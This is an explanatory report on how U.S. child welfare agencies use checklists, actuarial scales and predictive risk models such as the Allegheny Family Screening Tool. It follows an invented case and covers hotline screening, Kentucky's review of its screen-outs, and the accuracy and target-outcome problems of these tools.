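# Decision-support tools in U.S. child welfare, from hotline to reunification

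## The decisions in a child welfare case and the tools that inform them

Child welfare agencies are the state and county offices that respond when someone suspects a parent or caretaker of abusing or neglecting a child. Federal law sets a minimum definition of maltreatment (roughly, a recent act or failure to act that causes death, serious harm or sexual abuse, or that presents an imminent risk of serious harm), and each state writes its own definition within that minimum standard. State laws also require certain professionals, including teachers and doctors, to report suspected maltreatment. From the first phone call onward, agency staff and judges face a series of decision milestones, the points at which they decide whether to look into the report, whether the child is safe at home, where a removed child should live, and when the child can go back.

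The people making these choices are usually short of time and facts, and two workers in the same office can decide differently about similar families. Agencies have therefore given their staff structured tools, including checklists, point scales, and statistical models that compute a score from government records. The tool usually produces a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. When a worker or supervisor departs from the recommendation, or a policy requires a different decision, agencies call it an override.

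### One case from the hotline to closure

In an invented case in Wisconsin, a school counselor phones the child abuse hotline on a Tuesday morning about a six-year-old boy who has come in hungry three days in a row and who told her that he couldn't wake his mother up. His sister is under two.

The hotline worker, or screener, first decides whether to screen the call in, so that someone responds, or screen it out and close it. In federal terms, the call is a "referral" and becomes a "report" only if the agency screens it in. *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the Children's Bureau's annual federal count, lists the usual reasons for screening out: the call isn't about abuse or neglect, it contains too little information to act on, or another agency is better placed to respond. The screener has the counselor's account and any records on the family in the state's computer system. Those records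 will contain almost nothing if nobody has reported this mother before. In Wisconsin, a screened-in report gets a response within either 24 hours or five business days, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Wisconsin's Child Welfare Process Explained*. This screener chooses 24 hours because there is a toddler in the house.

Nationally, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the federal fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2024, and screened in 47.1 percent of them. These latest federal figures are reported in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog commentary with the same title as the federal report. The total is an estimate because several states don't report how many calls they screen out. *The Nation's Children* (2026), from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA), gives 4,087,496, apparently the sum of what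 states did report. The screen-in rate was 57.6 percent in 2017. Some of the states where the rate fell sharply credit centralized hotlines or new screening tools, including Structured Decision Making (SDM), a family of assessments from the nonprofit Evident Change with a separate tool for each main decision.

The case now goes to an investigator. (In some states a milder report would go to an "alternative response," in which a worker offers the family services and nobody rules on whether maltreatment occurred.) The investigator arrives on Wednesday morning and finds the mother drowsy, an open bottle of pills on a low table and not much food. He has to decide more or less on the spot whether the children can stay there that night, based only on what he sees and what the mother, the boy and the counselor tell him. The grandmother agrees to move in, and he writes that into a safety plan. Not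 every family gets a visit this quickly. The Children's Bureau put the median of states' average response times at 69 hours in 2023. The average worker handling investigations and alternative responses completed 66 that year, or more than one a week.

Nine days later the grandmother has gone back to her job, and the investigator finds the children alone with a mother he can't rouse. The agency goes to court. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *How the Child Welfare System Works*, a judge can place children in temporary care during the investigation, and later holds an adjudicatory hearing to decide from the evidence whether maltreatment occurred and whether the court should keep authority over the child. A judge who thinks the home is unsafe orders out-of-home care, sets the family's visits and orders services that the parents must complete (Center for Justice Innovation, 2022).

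Meanwhile, the investigator is still working toward a finding. In Wisconsin, the information-gathering runs for 60 days, after which the agency "substantiates" the report if a preponderance of the evidence indicates maltreatment (that is, if maltreatment is more likely than not). The removal can come before the finding, as it did in this family's case, although *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) lists the finding first. At the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families, the finding has no bearing on the safety decision and doesn't determine whether the family gets services.

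Agencies confirmed 532,228 children as victims in fiscal 2024, or 7.2 of every 1,000 children in the country. They were 15.8 percent of the children whose families got an investigation or alternative response; another 56.2 percent had a disposition of "unsubstantiated." The rate of confirmed cases fell 3 percent from the year before. Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026) call the long decline encouraging and note that reports to agencies have risen over the same period, so a drop in reporting doesn't explain it. Child Welfare Monitor, whose author criticizes agencies for pulling back from families, suggests that policy changes could explain much of the decline. State figures give this some support, because they suggest that the number of confirmed victims depends partly on what agencies do. New Jersey confirmed 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, and it's hard to believe that children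 in Maine are thirteen times as likely to suffer abuse or neglect.

Once the judge has ordered removal, the agency chooses where the children will live. Wisconsin prefers relatives to unrelated foster homes and group care, and the boy and his sister go to an aunt. About 175,000 children entered foster care in fiscal 2025, according to preliminary figures in the Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard*, and 43 percent of them went first to relatives or other kin. Workers recorded neglect as a circumstance in 55 percent of entries, a caretaker's drug use in 29 percent and physical abuse in 13 percent, so this family is fairly ordinary. On September 30, 2025, 331,747 children were in care, up from 327,364 a year earlier, partly because Washington State submitted data under the current rules for the first time.

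Over the following months, a caseworker watches how the visits go and whether the mother keeps up with treatment. By now the agency has a lot of information, including school and medical records, the aunt's observations and months of notes. The agency decides whether to seek reunification or another permanent home, such as adoption or guardianship, and the court reviews its plan. Of the 169,927 children who left care in fiscal 2025, 46 percent returned to their families, 26 percent were adopted, 10 percent went to guardians and 9 percent aged out. About half had been in care for less than eighteen months, and a fifth for more than three years. In this invented case, the mother finishes treatment and gets her children back after eleven months. The agency closes the case when it judges that she can keep them safe without its help.

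Staff know the most about this family at the end of the case, when they least need to guess. Chor and colleagues argue that, across the system, data are scarcest at the hotline and during the investigation, when agencies decide whether to investigate a family and whether to remove a child. They add that better information later cannot undo those decisions.

### Safety, risk and three kinds of tool

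An investigator visiting a home has to judge *safety*, meaning whether the children face serious harm now or very soon. NCWCIA's *Decision-Making in Child Welfare for Improved Safety Outcomes*, a federal brief for agencies, describes three things to consider: the threat itself (such as pills within a toddler's reach), the family's protective capacities (such as a grandmother who can move in) and the child's vulnerability (a one-year-old can't leave the room or phone anyone).

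*Risk* is the likelihood that a family will have a specified outcome, such as a new investigation, over the following months or years. It doesn't always match a child's current safety. A mother with five earlier investigations may well face a sixth, even though her children are safe this week because her sister lives with them. A father who has never been reported may score low on risk an hour after breaking a baby's arm. So a low risk score is no reason to leave a child at home, and removing a child needs more justification than a high score.

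To assess safety, agencies mostly use a consensus-based assessment, which is a form whose items and thresholds experts chose by agreement. An item might read "Caregiver's drug or alcohol use leaves the child without supervision: yes or no." The worker fills in the form, then reaches a conclusion by applying a rule to the answers or by using their own judgment. Experts have also written risk assessments this way, but according to NCWCIA, tools validated against outcomes have gradually replaced them.

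An actuarial assessment is a short point scale built from facts that were statistically related to later outcomes in past cases. A typical item would be "Earlier investigations of this household: none, 0 points; one, 1 point; two or more, 2 points." The worker adds up the points, and the total puts the family in a broad class such as low, moderate or high. The best-known example is the SDM risk scale, which workers complete after an investigation. In a systematic review, Hall et al. (2023) date the first such tool in the child welfare literature to 1984 and cite later studies in which actuarial scales predicted outcomes better than consensus-based ones and produced more agreement between workers.

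A predictive risk model uses software to compute a score from the family's administrative records, usually without a worker filling in a form. One input might be the number of months that any adult in the household spent in the county jail over the past three years, and a model can have hundreds of inputs like that. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used one at its hotline since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Ordinary regression can produce either a point scale for a form or a computed score. The two differ in who supplies the facts, how many facts they use, and how finely they divide families. NCWCIA worries about models that label harmless families as likely abusers, and advises agencies to use the scores to find families for early services and not to treat them as equivalent to clinical judgment.

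An agency may well use all three kinds at different milestones, but Chor and colleagues observe that it rarely has a coherent framework to join them. Researchers have also studied some uses more than others. In their *Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) examined 50 papers and agency reports on such tools and found that 28 dealt with the risk of future maltreatment, 15 with recommending a placement, and only 2 with matching children to foster parents.

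### What "accurate" means

The 1984 scale predicted with 74 percent accuracy whether physical abuse would recur within two years. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when most cases turn out fine. For example, if abuse recurred in a quarter of the families, answering "no" every time would be right 75 percent of the time but would miss every child in danger. Researchers therefore use other measures.

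In this example, a tool has scored each of ten invented families from 1 to 20. Its target outcome, the recorded event its designers want it to predict, is a child's removal within two years.

| Family | Score | Removal within two years? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | Yes |
| B | 17 | No |
| C | 15 | Yes |
| D | 12 | No |
| E | 10 | No |
| F | 9 | Yes |
| G | 7 | No |
| H | 5 | No |
| I | 4 | No |
| J | 2 | No |

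Say the agency flags every family with a score of 12 or more. That flags A, B, C and D.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged families that have the outcome. Here it is 2 of 4, or 50 percent.
- **Recall** is the share of families with the outcome that the tool flagged. It caught A and C and missed F, so 2 of 3, or 67 percent.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of families *without* the outcome that the tool flagged anyway. There are seven such families and it flagged B and D, so 2 of 7, or 29 percent.

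All of these figures depend on the threshold the agency sets. If the agency lowers it to 9, the tool also flags F, raising recall to 100 percent, but it wrongly flags E as well, and the false-positive rate rises to 3 in 7.

The last measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), doesn't require a line between flagged and unflagged families. It is the chance that a randomly chosen family with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen family without it. In the example, three families had a removal and seven didn't, which makes 21 possible pairs. A outscores all seven families without a removal, C outscores six and F outscores four. That is 17 pairs out of 21, an AUC of 0.81. A tool that scored families at random would get about 0.5. Hall uses a common rule of thumb that rates an AUC of 0.90 or more as excellent, 0.80 to 0.90 as good, 0.70 to 0.80 as fair and anything lower as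 poor. The invented tool rates as good under this rule, although half its flags are wrong.

Precision is lower when the outcome is rare. In the table, 30 percent of families had a removal. If the same tool screened 1,000 families of whom only 30 will have a removal, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 20 of the 30 and about 277 of the other 970. Precision would drop from 50 percent to about 7 percent, while the AUC would stay the same. Knowing that a child welfare model has an AUC of 0.8 is therefore not enough to interpret a flag without also knowing how common the outcome is.

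Statistics cannot settle where to set the threshold for a flag, because that depends on which error is worse. If a flag led straight to removal, a false positive would be a child taken from a safe home and a false negative would be a child left in a dangerous one. NCWCIA notes that false negatives often drive policy, and that some false positives may never be discovered because nobody finds out what would have happened had the child stayed home. Workers also have their own thresholds. Two workers can agree on how worrying a family is, yet one will remove the child and the other, who leans toward keeping families together, will not. A tool that makes their assessments more consistent may therefore still leave them making different decisions.

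### Where the records come from

The information in the right-hand column of that table comes, in practice, from the files that caseworkers keep to run their cases. In 1995 the federal government began to fund automated state case-management systems called SACWIS, which Saxena and colleagues describe as the foundation on which agencies built their actuarial tools. States have since been replacing them with a newer generation, CCWIS. Both generations contain what busy workers typed in, and the quality varies by worker and agency.

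States submit extracts of these records to two national collections. The National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) covers investigations and alternative responses. Each state maps its own fields onto a common format, producing a file with one record for each child on each report, according to the Children's Bureau's *National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) Child File (FY2024)* (2026). The Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System (AFCARS) holds case-level information on every child in foster care, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Data and Statistics* page. The national counts of victims and of foster children come from these two collections.

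They are much less useful for studying the hotline. NCANDS has child-level records only where the agency completed a response, and it includes screened-out calls only as state totals, if at all. Pennsylvania is an extreme case because it routes less serious neglect concerns into a separate stream, General Protective Services, which doesn't appear in NCANDS, according to Child Welfare Monitor. In 2024 that stream received 176,496 reports, compared with 41,070 in the stream that does appear. Researchers studying screening in Pennsylvania, where the AFST is used, therefore need state or county records.

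A county can also link its child welfare files to records from other public services. Hall checked published models for sources including criminal and juvenile justice records, medical data and welfare benefits. Linking helps most at the hotline, where the screener may otherwise have only the caller's account, but it gives an agency more information about some families than others, because a household that has never needed public benefits or met the police has few records to link. The outcome data have a similar problem. Chor and colleagues give the example of a heavily policed neighborhood, which may produce more hotline calls and investigations than a neighborhood where just as much abuse occurs but goes unreported. A model fitted to those records would correctly predict that families in the first neighborhood are more likely to face an investigation, but an agency couldn't tell from the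 records whether their children are in more danger.

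## Screening hotline reports with written criteria

A hotline can screen calls by giving screeners written definitions of maltreatment and having them compare the caller's account with each one. This method doesn't require fitting a model to past records. California's counties use it through the SDM hotline tools, which determine whether a worker will visit the family and how soon. Evident Change scheduled version 3.5 of the tools to go live on January 2, 2024.

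### From the call to a screening decision

Screeners screen out some calls without applying the definitions. They do this, and record the reason, if nobody in the household is under 18, if the call repeats an existing report and adds nothing, if the child lives in another county, or if a parent has lawfully surrendered a newborn at a hospital. California calls screening out "evaluating out."

For every other call, the screener works through a list of criteria grouped under physical abuse, emotional abuse, neglect and sexual abuse, and ticks each one that the caller's information meets. The criteria carry no points. If the screener ticks one or more, the family gets an in-person response. If none applies, the screener evaluates the call out.

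Small words in the definitions can determine whether a report meets them. Los Angeles County's child welfare department (DCFS) tells its staff to watch for the difference between "and" and "or," and to read each definition "all the way to the period." For example, a child with a mild or moderate condition meets the definition of inadequate medical care only if the parent is failing to get or follow treatment *and* the condition is getting worse as a result. A boy with mild, stable asthma whose parents forget his inhaler therefore doesn't meet it. If the condition is severe and chronic, it is enough that important parts of the care are missing, so a girl with diabetes whose parents give her only some of her insulin may well meet the definition. All general neglect must also put the child at substantial risk of serious physical harm or illness, and a family's poverty doesn't count as neglect.

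The form permits a few overrides in each direction. Even when no criterion applies, a screener can send a worker if the police or a tribal agency asks for one, or if a local protocol calls for an interview. A screener can evaluate out a call that does meet a criterion if the caller can't give enough information to locate the child, if another agency has jurisdiction, or if the allegation is purely historical. The historical override applies only if the child is at least ten, the events happened more than a year ago, nobody has reported the family since, and the conditions behind the incident are gone.

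### Setting the response time

After screening in a call, the screener uses a decision tree to choose between a first visit within 24 hours and one within 10 days (5 days in Los Angeles County). Each type of allegation has its own tree.

Suppose a teacher calls about a nine-year-old boy with a large bruise on his upper arm. He told her that his father hit him there with an open hand the night before. His mother knows and has sent the father to stay with his brother. A bruise that a caregiver caused on purpose meets the criterion for a non-accidental injury, so the screener ticks that criterion and turns to the physical abuse tree.

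| Question in the tree | Answer for this boy |
|---|---|
| Does he need medical care now because of the alleged abuse? | No |
| Was the caregiver's behavior dangerous (a closed fist, choking, a belt buckle)? | No |
| Is the injured child under two, or unable to move about? | No |
| Is another caregiver responding protectively? | Yes, his mother |
| Is he especially vulnerable, or afraid to go home? | No, and his teachers see him every day |
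| Has anyone investigated this caregiver for physical abuse before? | No |
| Is violence between the adults likely to affect his safety in the next 10 days? | No |

A screener stops as soon as the answers determine a response time, which may take fewer than all seven questions. Here, all the answers support the same response time, 10 days.

If the blow had instead left a deep cut, and the boy could lose some use of his arm without treatment that day, the first answer would be yes. The response time would then be 24 hours, even though the father's history and the mother's behavior were the same. Injuries this severe also trigger an automatic 24-hour response, so the screener can skip the decision tree.

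The screener then checks whether any overrides apply. A policy override shortens a 10-day response to 24 hours if the family seems about to flee, if a police officer asks for an immediate response, or if evidence would be lost by waiting. Another can extend a 24-hour response to 10 days when the child is away from the alleged abuser and won't be back with him in that time. This might apply here if the father is staying with his brother for a long time. A screener who wants a different response time for some other reason can use a discretionary override, with a supervisor's approval.

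Callers often can't answer the screener's questions. A teacher, for example, might not know what a child's mother has done. The screener should then ask in other ways and, if the answer is still unclear, choose the one that better protects the child. This rule makes fast responses more common when callers know little, so an anonymous neighbor's vague report can get a quicker visit than a teacher's detailed one.

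### Why these tools are consensus-based

The criteria combine California law with the judgment of people who work in the system, so the assessment is consensus-based. It doesn't estimate how likely the boy is to be hurt again, even though some of its questions, such as those about earlier investigations, resemble items on a risk scale. Allegheny County's AFST, by comparison, computes a score from a family's records.

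Evident Change's *SDM Version 3.5 Pending Updates* (2023) describes how state officials, tribal representatives, trainers and county staff revised the definitions in statewide workgroups. The note that poverty isn't neglect follows a California statute, Assembly Bill 2085. The workgroups also changed "exposure to domestic violence" to "emotional harm related to domestic violence," so that screeners would look for an effect on the child and not just for violence in the home. None of these changes required fitting new data. By contrast, Evident Change notes that any change to the items or weights in the SDM risk assessment, a separate actuarial tool, would require a new validation study.

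Experts working under different state laws also set different thresholds. Oregon uses an SDM screening tool too, and Evident Change's *Structured Decision-Making Tool in Screening* (2022) defines neglect there as failures of care "likely to endanger the child's health or welfare." That standard looks easier to meet than California's, which requires a substantial risk of serious physical harm. Oregon's definition also covers chronic neglect, in which harm builds up over time even if no single incident looks alarming. Screeners who follow their state's form correctly could therefore send a worker to a family in Portland but not to an identical family in Sacramento.

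### Do screeners apply them consistently, and do they pick the right calls?

Written screening criteria can fail because screeners misapply the definitions, or because the definitions exclude some children in danger even when screeners apply them correctly.

Reliability means that two screeners who hear the same call tick the same boxes, and compliance means that they fill in the form as the manual requires. Agencies have rules meant to secure both. In Los Angeles County, workers must complete the hotline tools before their shift ends, and they cannot back-date a form in the software. The county's Department of Children and Family Services also warns staff not to enter "unknown" for a question they never asked. It expects Structured Decision Making (SDM) to make decisions more consistent "when effectively implemented," but this describes the tool's purpose, and the rules guarantee only that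 a form exists for each call. To measure reliability, an agency could play the same recorded calls to several screeners and count how often they agree. It could measure compliance by comparing recordings with the finished forms.

The *safety at screening report* from Oregon's Department of Human Services gives some figures on the second kind of failure. The department followed reports for two years and found that 13 percent of those assigned for investigation led to a child's removal, as did 8 percent of those not assigned.

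That gap is small. If Oregon had assigned exactly half of 1,000 reports, there would have been 65 removals among the 500 assigned and 40 among the other 500. In the first section's terms, precision would be 13 percent and recall 62 percent, compared with a recall of about 50 percent if reports were picked by coin toss.

But the comparison is a rough test of screening. Some of the 8 percent may have been fine at the time of the call and had a crisis a year later. Some of the 13 percent may have had a removal partly because an investigator found something during a visit. Screening criteria are also meant to identify calls that the law requires the agency to answer, not to predict removal. Oregon DHS used the figures to argue for adding a data-based system. They reflect its screening process as a whole, including the time pressure and caseloads that screeners worked under, so they are not a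 trial of the SDM form.

### Kentucky's review of its hotline

Kentucky also uses SDM at intake, and its legislature recently examined how. Every adult in the state must report suspected abuse or neglect. The Department for Community Based Services (DCBS) takes the reports at a central intake, where staff use a tool with a screening part and a response-priority part, according to Kentucky DCBS's *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria*. The department generally accepts only reports about a child's caretaker, with exceptions for human trafficking and female genital mutilation. It passes other reports about non-caretakers to police and prosecutors. Kentucky DCBS's *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake* requires a supervisor to approve each report that doesn't meet the criteria before the worker's shift ends, which is a useful check against wrongly screening out reports.

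In December 2025 a legislative oversight committee asked its staff to describe how this process works and how many reports go through it. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's report, *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, was adopted on October 8, 2026. The study had a limited scope, and the committee didn't ask staff to judge whether the decisions in a sample of screened-out calls were right.

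The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) gives the commission's 2025 figures: 58,778 reports investigated, 33,827 that didn't meet the criteria and 27,695 that the department flagged as needing resources.

The memorandum also addresses three common critiques of the department's intake process. The first is that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute. If so, screeners could follow the tool faithfully and still turn away calls that the law covers, and better training wouldn't fix it. The second is that intake doesn't link repeated reports about the same family. A tool that compares each call separately with a threshold would screen out five calls about the same family if each fell slightly short. California's tools do use family history in places. For example, in counties with a community-services track, screeners count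 earlier investigations when deciding whether to offer that track to a family they have evaluated out. The third critique is that neglect screening fails to distinguish neglect from poverty. Correcting this would keep some families out, while widening the criteria would bring more in. An agency could do both, but only by rewriting individual definitions, as California did, not by making the whole tool stricter or looser.

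Weeks later, a newspaper investigation, *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026), reported that dozens of children a year die or nearly die after the state has screened out an earlier report about them. The state's review panel for such cases counted 79 in 2024 and 63 in 2025, according to The Louisville Focal. One was a Louisville girl who was eight years old and weighed 22 pounds when first responders found her in November 2023. A year earlier, the state had screened out a report from someone worried about her past infections and poor bathing, according to *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026).

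It seems that somebody should have gone to the house. California lists infection as an example of harm from poor hygiene, so a screener there would have had reason to ask what caused the infections and how serious they were. Still, we can't judge the screening from the deaths and near-deaths alone. Kentucky received roughly 90,000 reports a year from 2019 to 2024 and screened out about half. Even if all 79 of the 2024 cases came from a single year's screen-outs, they would be fewer than 2 in every 1,000. Many of the other calls may have looked just as worrying, and the agency can't rank them using a form with no probabilities.

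Workload may be a bigger problem than the wording of the criteria. In 2016 the review panel wrote that "the process for screening out cases may also serve to control workload." Kentucky law limits social workers to 25 cases each, but the average in June 2026 was 30. If supervisors know that nobody is free to investigate, they may decide that a borderline call doesn't meet the criteria, however they are worded.

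The agency responded publicly to the press coverage, not to the legislative memorandum. Beth Fisher, a spokesperson for the Cabinet for Health and Family Services, DCBS's parent agency, told reporters that its information system now sends urgent alerts when new risk information appears on an active case, and that higher pay and recruitment have helped reduce caseloads. The alerts only partly address the complaint about unlinked reports, because a family whose reports have all been screened out may have no active case. Governor Andy Beshear called for money to hire more social workers and for a review of the whole system, according to The Louisville Focal's *Beshear Calls Child Abuse Deaths a 'Tragedy'* (2026).

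### Reading screen-in rates across states

Kentucky investigated 49 percent of the 120,300 reports in the legislative count for 2025, close to Child Welfare Monitor's national figure of 47.1 percent for fiscal 2024. The Louisville Focal describes Kentucky's screening rate as outpacing most other states'. Both could be true, because a few large states can pull the national figure away from the typical state's rate.

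The rate also depends on which calls are counted. In Kentucky, the share of reports investigated rises from 49 to 63 percent if the 27,695 reports flagged as needing resources are excluded. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services also leaves several other kinds of call out of its count of allegations, such as requests for help from the police or from other states, so totals for the state vary. *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (Downs and Barbee, 2025) puts the number of reports in 2024–2025 at nearly 55,000, less than half the legislative total for 2025. The *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025) require the Cabinet to publish monthly counts of all reports and of those that met the criteria. Outsiders can therefore follow one set of definitions over time within Kentucky, but not across states.

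Even if two states count calls the same way, their screen-in rates can differ because of what people call about. Suppose both states use the same criteria and each receives 1,000 calls that meet them, but the first also receives 1,000 calls about minor worries and the second receives 3,000. The first state screens in 50 percent of its calls and the second 25 percent, though their screeners treat every family alike. A state that requires every adult to report, as Kentucky does, might get more of the minor calls.

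A low screen-in rate is weak evidence that a state's criteria are too strict, and a falling rate is hard to interpret when a state introduces a new tool and a centralized hotline at the same time. In a fairer comparison, trained screeners would apply both California's and Oregon's criteria to the same few hundred calls. Any difference in the share screened in would then come from the criteria, and researchers could look up what later happened to the children who were screened in under one state's criteria but not the other's.

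## Scoring hotline reports with a statistical model

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to rank its hotline calls, which a hotline using written criteria alone cannot do.

Before then, the county used no screening tool. Screeners had to look through the county's records on each family and didn't have time to make sense of them all. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that screeners screened in almost half of the lowest-risk calls and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels presumably come from applying the model to old calls. If so, the comparison shows that screeners' decisions often differed from the model's ranking, but not that the ranking was better than their judgment.

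### Which calls get a score

The AFST informs decisions only on General Protective Services (GPS) reports, which cover matters like neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. The county can investigate these reports or close them, but it must investigate every report of abuse in Pennsylvania's other stream, Child Protective Services (CPS). *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) found that GPS reports made up about 82 percent of referrals in its study period from late 2019. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported more than 10,000 GPS calls in 2016 and noted that some reflect poverty rather than abuse.

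A screener who takes a GPS call checks the details with the caller, adds anyone else in the household, and looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. The screener generates a score only after these steps. At busy times, though, screeners informally sorted calls by how serious they seemed before anyone had entered the details. In 2018 the county brought in data entry specialists, partly so scores would arrive in time to be useful.

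### From records to a probability

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built version 2. They started with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one referral. They added 451 variables to each record about the child, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and others on the referral, using child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. Some variables in the finished model are predictable, such as the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days or the months a parent has spent in the county jail. Others are more surprising, such as whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth and whether the call came in before noon.

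The target outcome is a court-ordered removal within two years of the referral. The researchers used only the 45,801 records in which the county had screened the child in, and set aside 30 percent of those for testing. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a child's variables, x₁ to xₖ, into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

Each b is a weight. A positive weight means that, other things equal, the variable went with more removals in the past data. Suppose the sum in the brackets comes to −1 for some child. The formula then gives a probability of 27 percent. If a parent's time in jail adds another 0.3 to the sum, the probability rises to 33 percent. (These numbers are invented, but the county releases the real weights on request.)

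With 451 variables, an ordinary regression tends to pick up coincidences that don't recur in new cases. The researchers therefore used a variant called LASSO, which chooses the weights that maximize

log-likelihood − λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

The log-likelihood measures how well the weights fit the past outcomes. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to exactly zero. In version 2, 126 variables kept a nonzero weight. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gerchick and colleagues (2023) audited the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. Their paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, reports that the developers chose the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of the best they could get.

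Vaithianathan and colleagues also tried a random forest and XGBoost, more elaborate methods that both combine hundreds of decision trees. Their AUCs were 0.763 and 0.758, about the same as LASSO's 0.760. Ordinary logistic regression reached only 0.640. The team chose LASSO largely because a list of weights is easier to install and debug.

### From a probability to a recommendation

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the probability. The developers set the scores by ranking the child records by probability and dividing them into twenty equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child's probability would have been in the top 5 percent among children reported in 2010–2014. In the test data, only about 55 percent of children who scored 20 were removed from their homes within two years.

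Every child on the referral gets a score, and the county uses the highest one for the whole family. What happens next depends on that score and on the children's ages:

| Highest score and ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol," without a number | Screen in |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol," without a number | Screen out |
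| Anything else | The score | None |

County documents are inconsistent about whether a 16-year-old counts for the high-risk rule. A supervisor can override either default. If the county decides to investigate, the investigator does not see the score.

The ACLU researchers give the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score of 18 puts the family under the high-risk protocol. If the 15-year-old had scored 12, the screener would see that score but no default, because the youngest child is under seven.

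Taking the highest score also makes high scores more common. By design, 15 percent of child records score 18 or more, but about 24 percent of referrals fall under the high-risk rule. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of at least one score that high. The true figure is lower because siblings share parents and therefore many records, but larger families still have more chances to get a high score.

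When version 2 began, the low-risk default applied only to referrals that scored 10 or less and in which every child was at least 12 years old, which was 4 percent of referrals. The county widened it in October 2019. Over roughly the next year and a half, 8.7 percent of children in GPS reports fell under the low-risk protocol and 25.4 percent under the high-risk one, so the default was still to investigate for about three times as many children as fell under the low-risk default.

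### Three versions and their accuracy

| Version | In use | Target | Records | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal, and re-referral after a screen-out | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health, public benefits | 0.77 to 0.78 (too high) |
| 2 | From November 29, 2018, with new weights in July 2019 | Removal only | Added birth records and the current allegations; dropped public benefits and most behavioral health fields | 0.76 |
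| 3 | By early 2023 | Removal only | Includes behavioral health diagnoses again | None on the county's page |

Version 1 had two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again within two years. Screeners saw only the higher score. The developers dropped the second model because repeated calls often come from things like custody disputes, and because Black children are most overrepresented at the point of referral, so a model of future referrals reproduces that imbalance. Screeners also thought the second model's high scores were a poor guide to which calls deserved an investigation.

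The developers had to make some of the other changes because the public benefits data no longer matched the data used for version 1 and the county's services had started to classify behavioral health diagnoses differently. A model like this can become inaccurate when another office changes how it fills in a field, even if no one changes the model.

Version 1's AUC was inflated, so the drop in version 2 doesn't mean that the tool got worse. When the developers split the version 1 data for testing, they kept each child's records together but let siblings fall on opposite sides. As a result, the test included families that were also in the training data. For version 2, they kept all the children on a referral together. Version 2's AUC of 0.76 is "fair" by the rule of thumb that Hall uses, and it was slightly higher for non-Black children (0.77) than for Black children (0.74).

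At the high-risk threshold, version 2 flagged 23.8 percent of test referrals. A removal followed in 47.6 percent of the flagged referrals (precision), and these made up 53.7 percent of all referrals in which a removal followed (recall). The text of the same report gives 43 percent for precision and 55 percent for recall. The first set of figures implies that a removal followed in about 13 percent of unflagged referrals. Among the few referrals under the original low-risk rule, the share was 7.6 percent, which is not negligible for a group that the tool recommends closing.

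The county had investigated all the test referrals. Removal is less common among calls in general, so precision would be lower there. The developers trained the model without the calls that screeners had closed, but figures from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggest that its ranking holds for that kind of call too. They scored GPS reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the hotline had any scores. Among children whose reports screeners had closed, 7.1 percent of the high-risk group had a removal within 180 days, compared with 0.4 percent of the low-risk group. That's a large difference, though 93 percent of the high-risk group had no removal in that time.

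Version 3 is harder to assess. The ACLU researchers use the name for the model running when they wrote their 2023 paper, while the county's 2024 paper applies it to scores from as early as July 2019. In October 2026, the county's web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use but gave no version number or measure of accuracy. Version 2's figures may no longer apply after years of changes to the records and the weights.

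### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The main dispute about the design is over what the model predicts. Nobody has a complete record of which children suffer abuse or neglect, so the developers chose to predict removal from the home, which the county does record. But removal is a decision by the agency and the court, and it can depend on how cautious the caseworker is or whether a grandmother has a spare room, as well as on the danger to the child. Some children suffer serious harm and stay at home, and others are removed from homes where they would have been safe. If the agency has been quicker to remove children from some kinds of family, a model can predict removals well partly by reproducing that pattern.

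The ACLU researchers add that the score can influence the outcome used to judge it. The county partly addresses this by hiding the score from investigators, so a high score can't directly influence their decisions about removing a child. It can still lead to an investigation that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and few removals happen without one. Version 2 was trained on referrals made before the tool existed, which limits the problem, but a model trained on later referrals would be more exposed.

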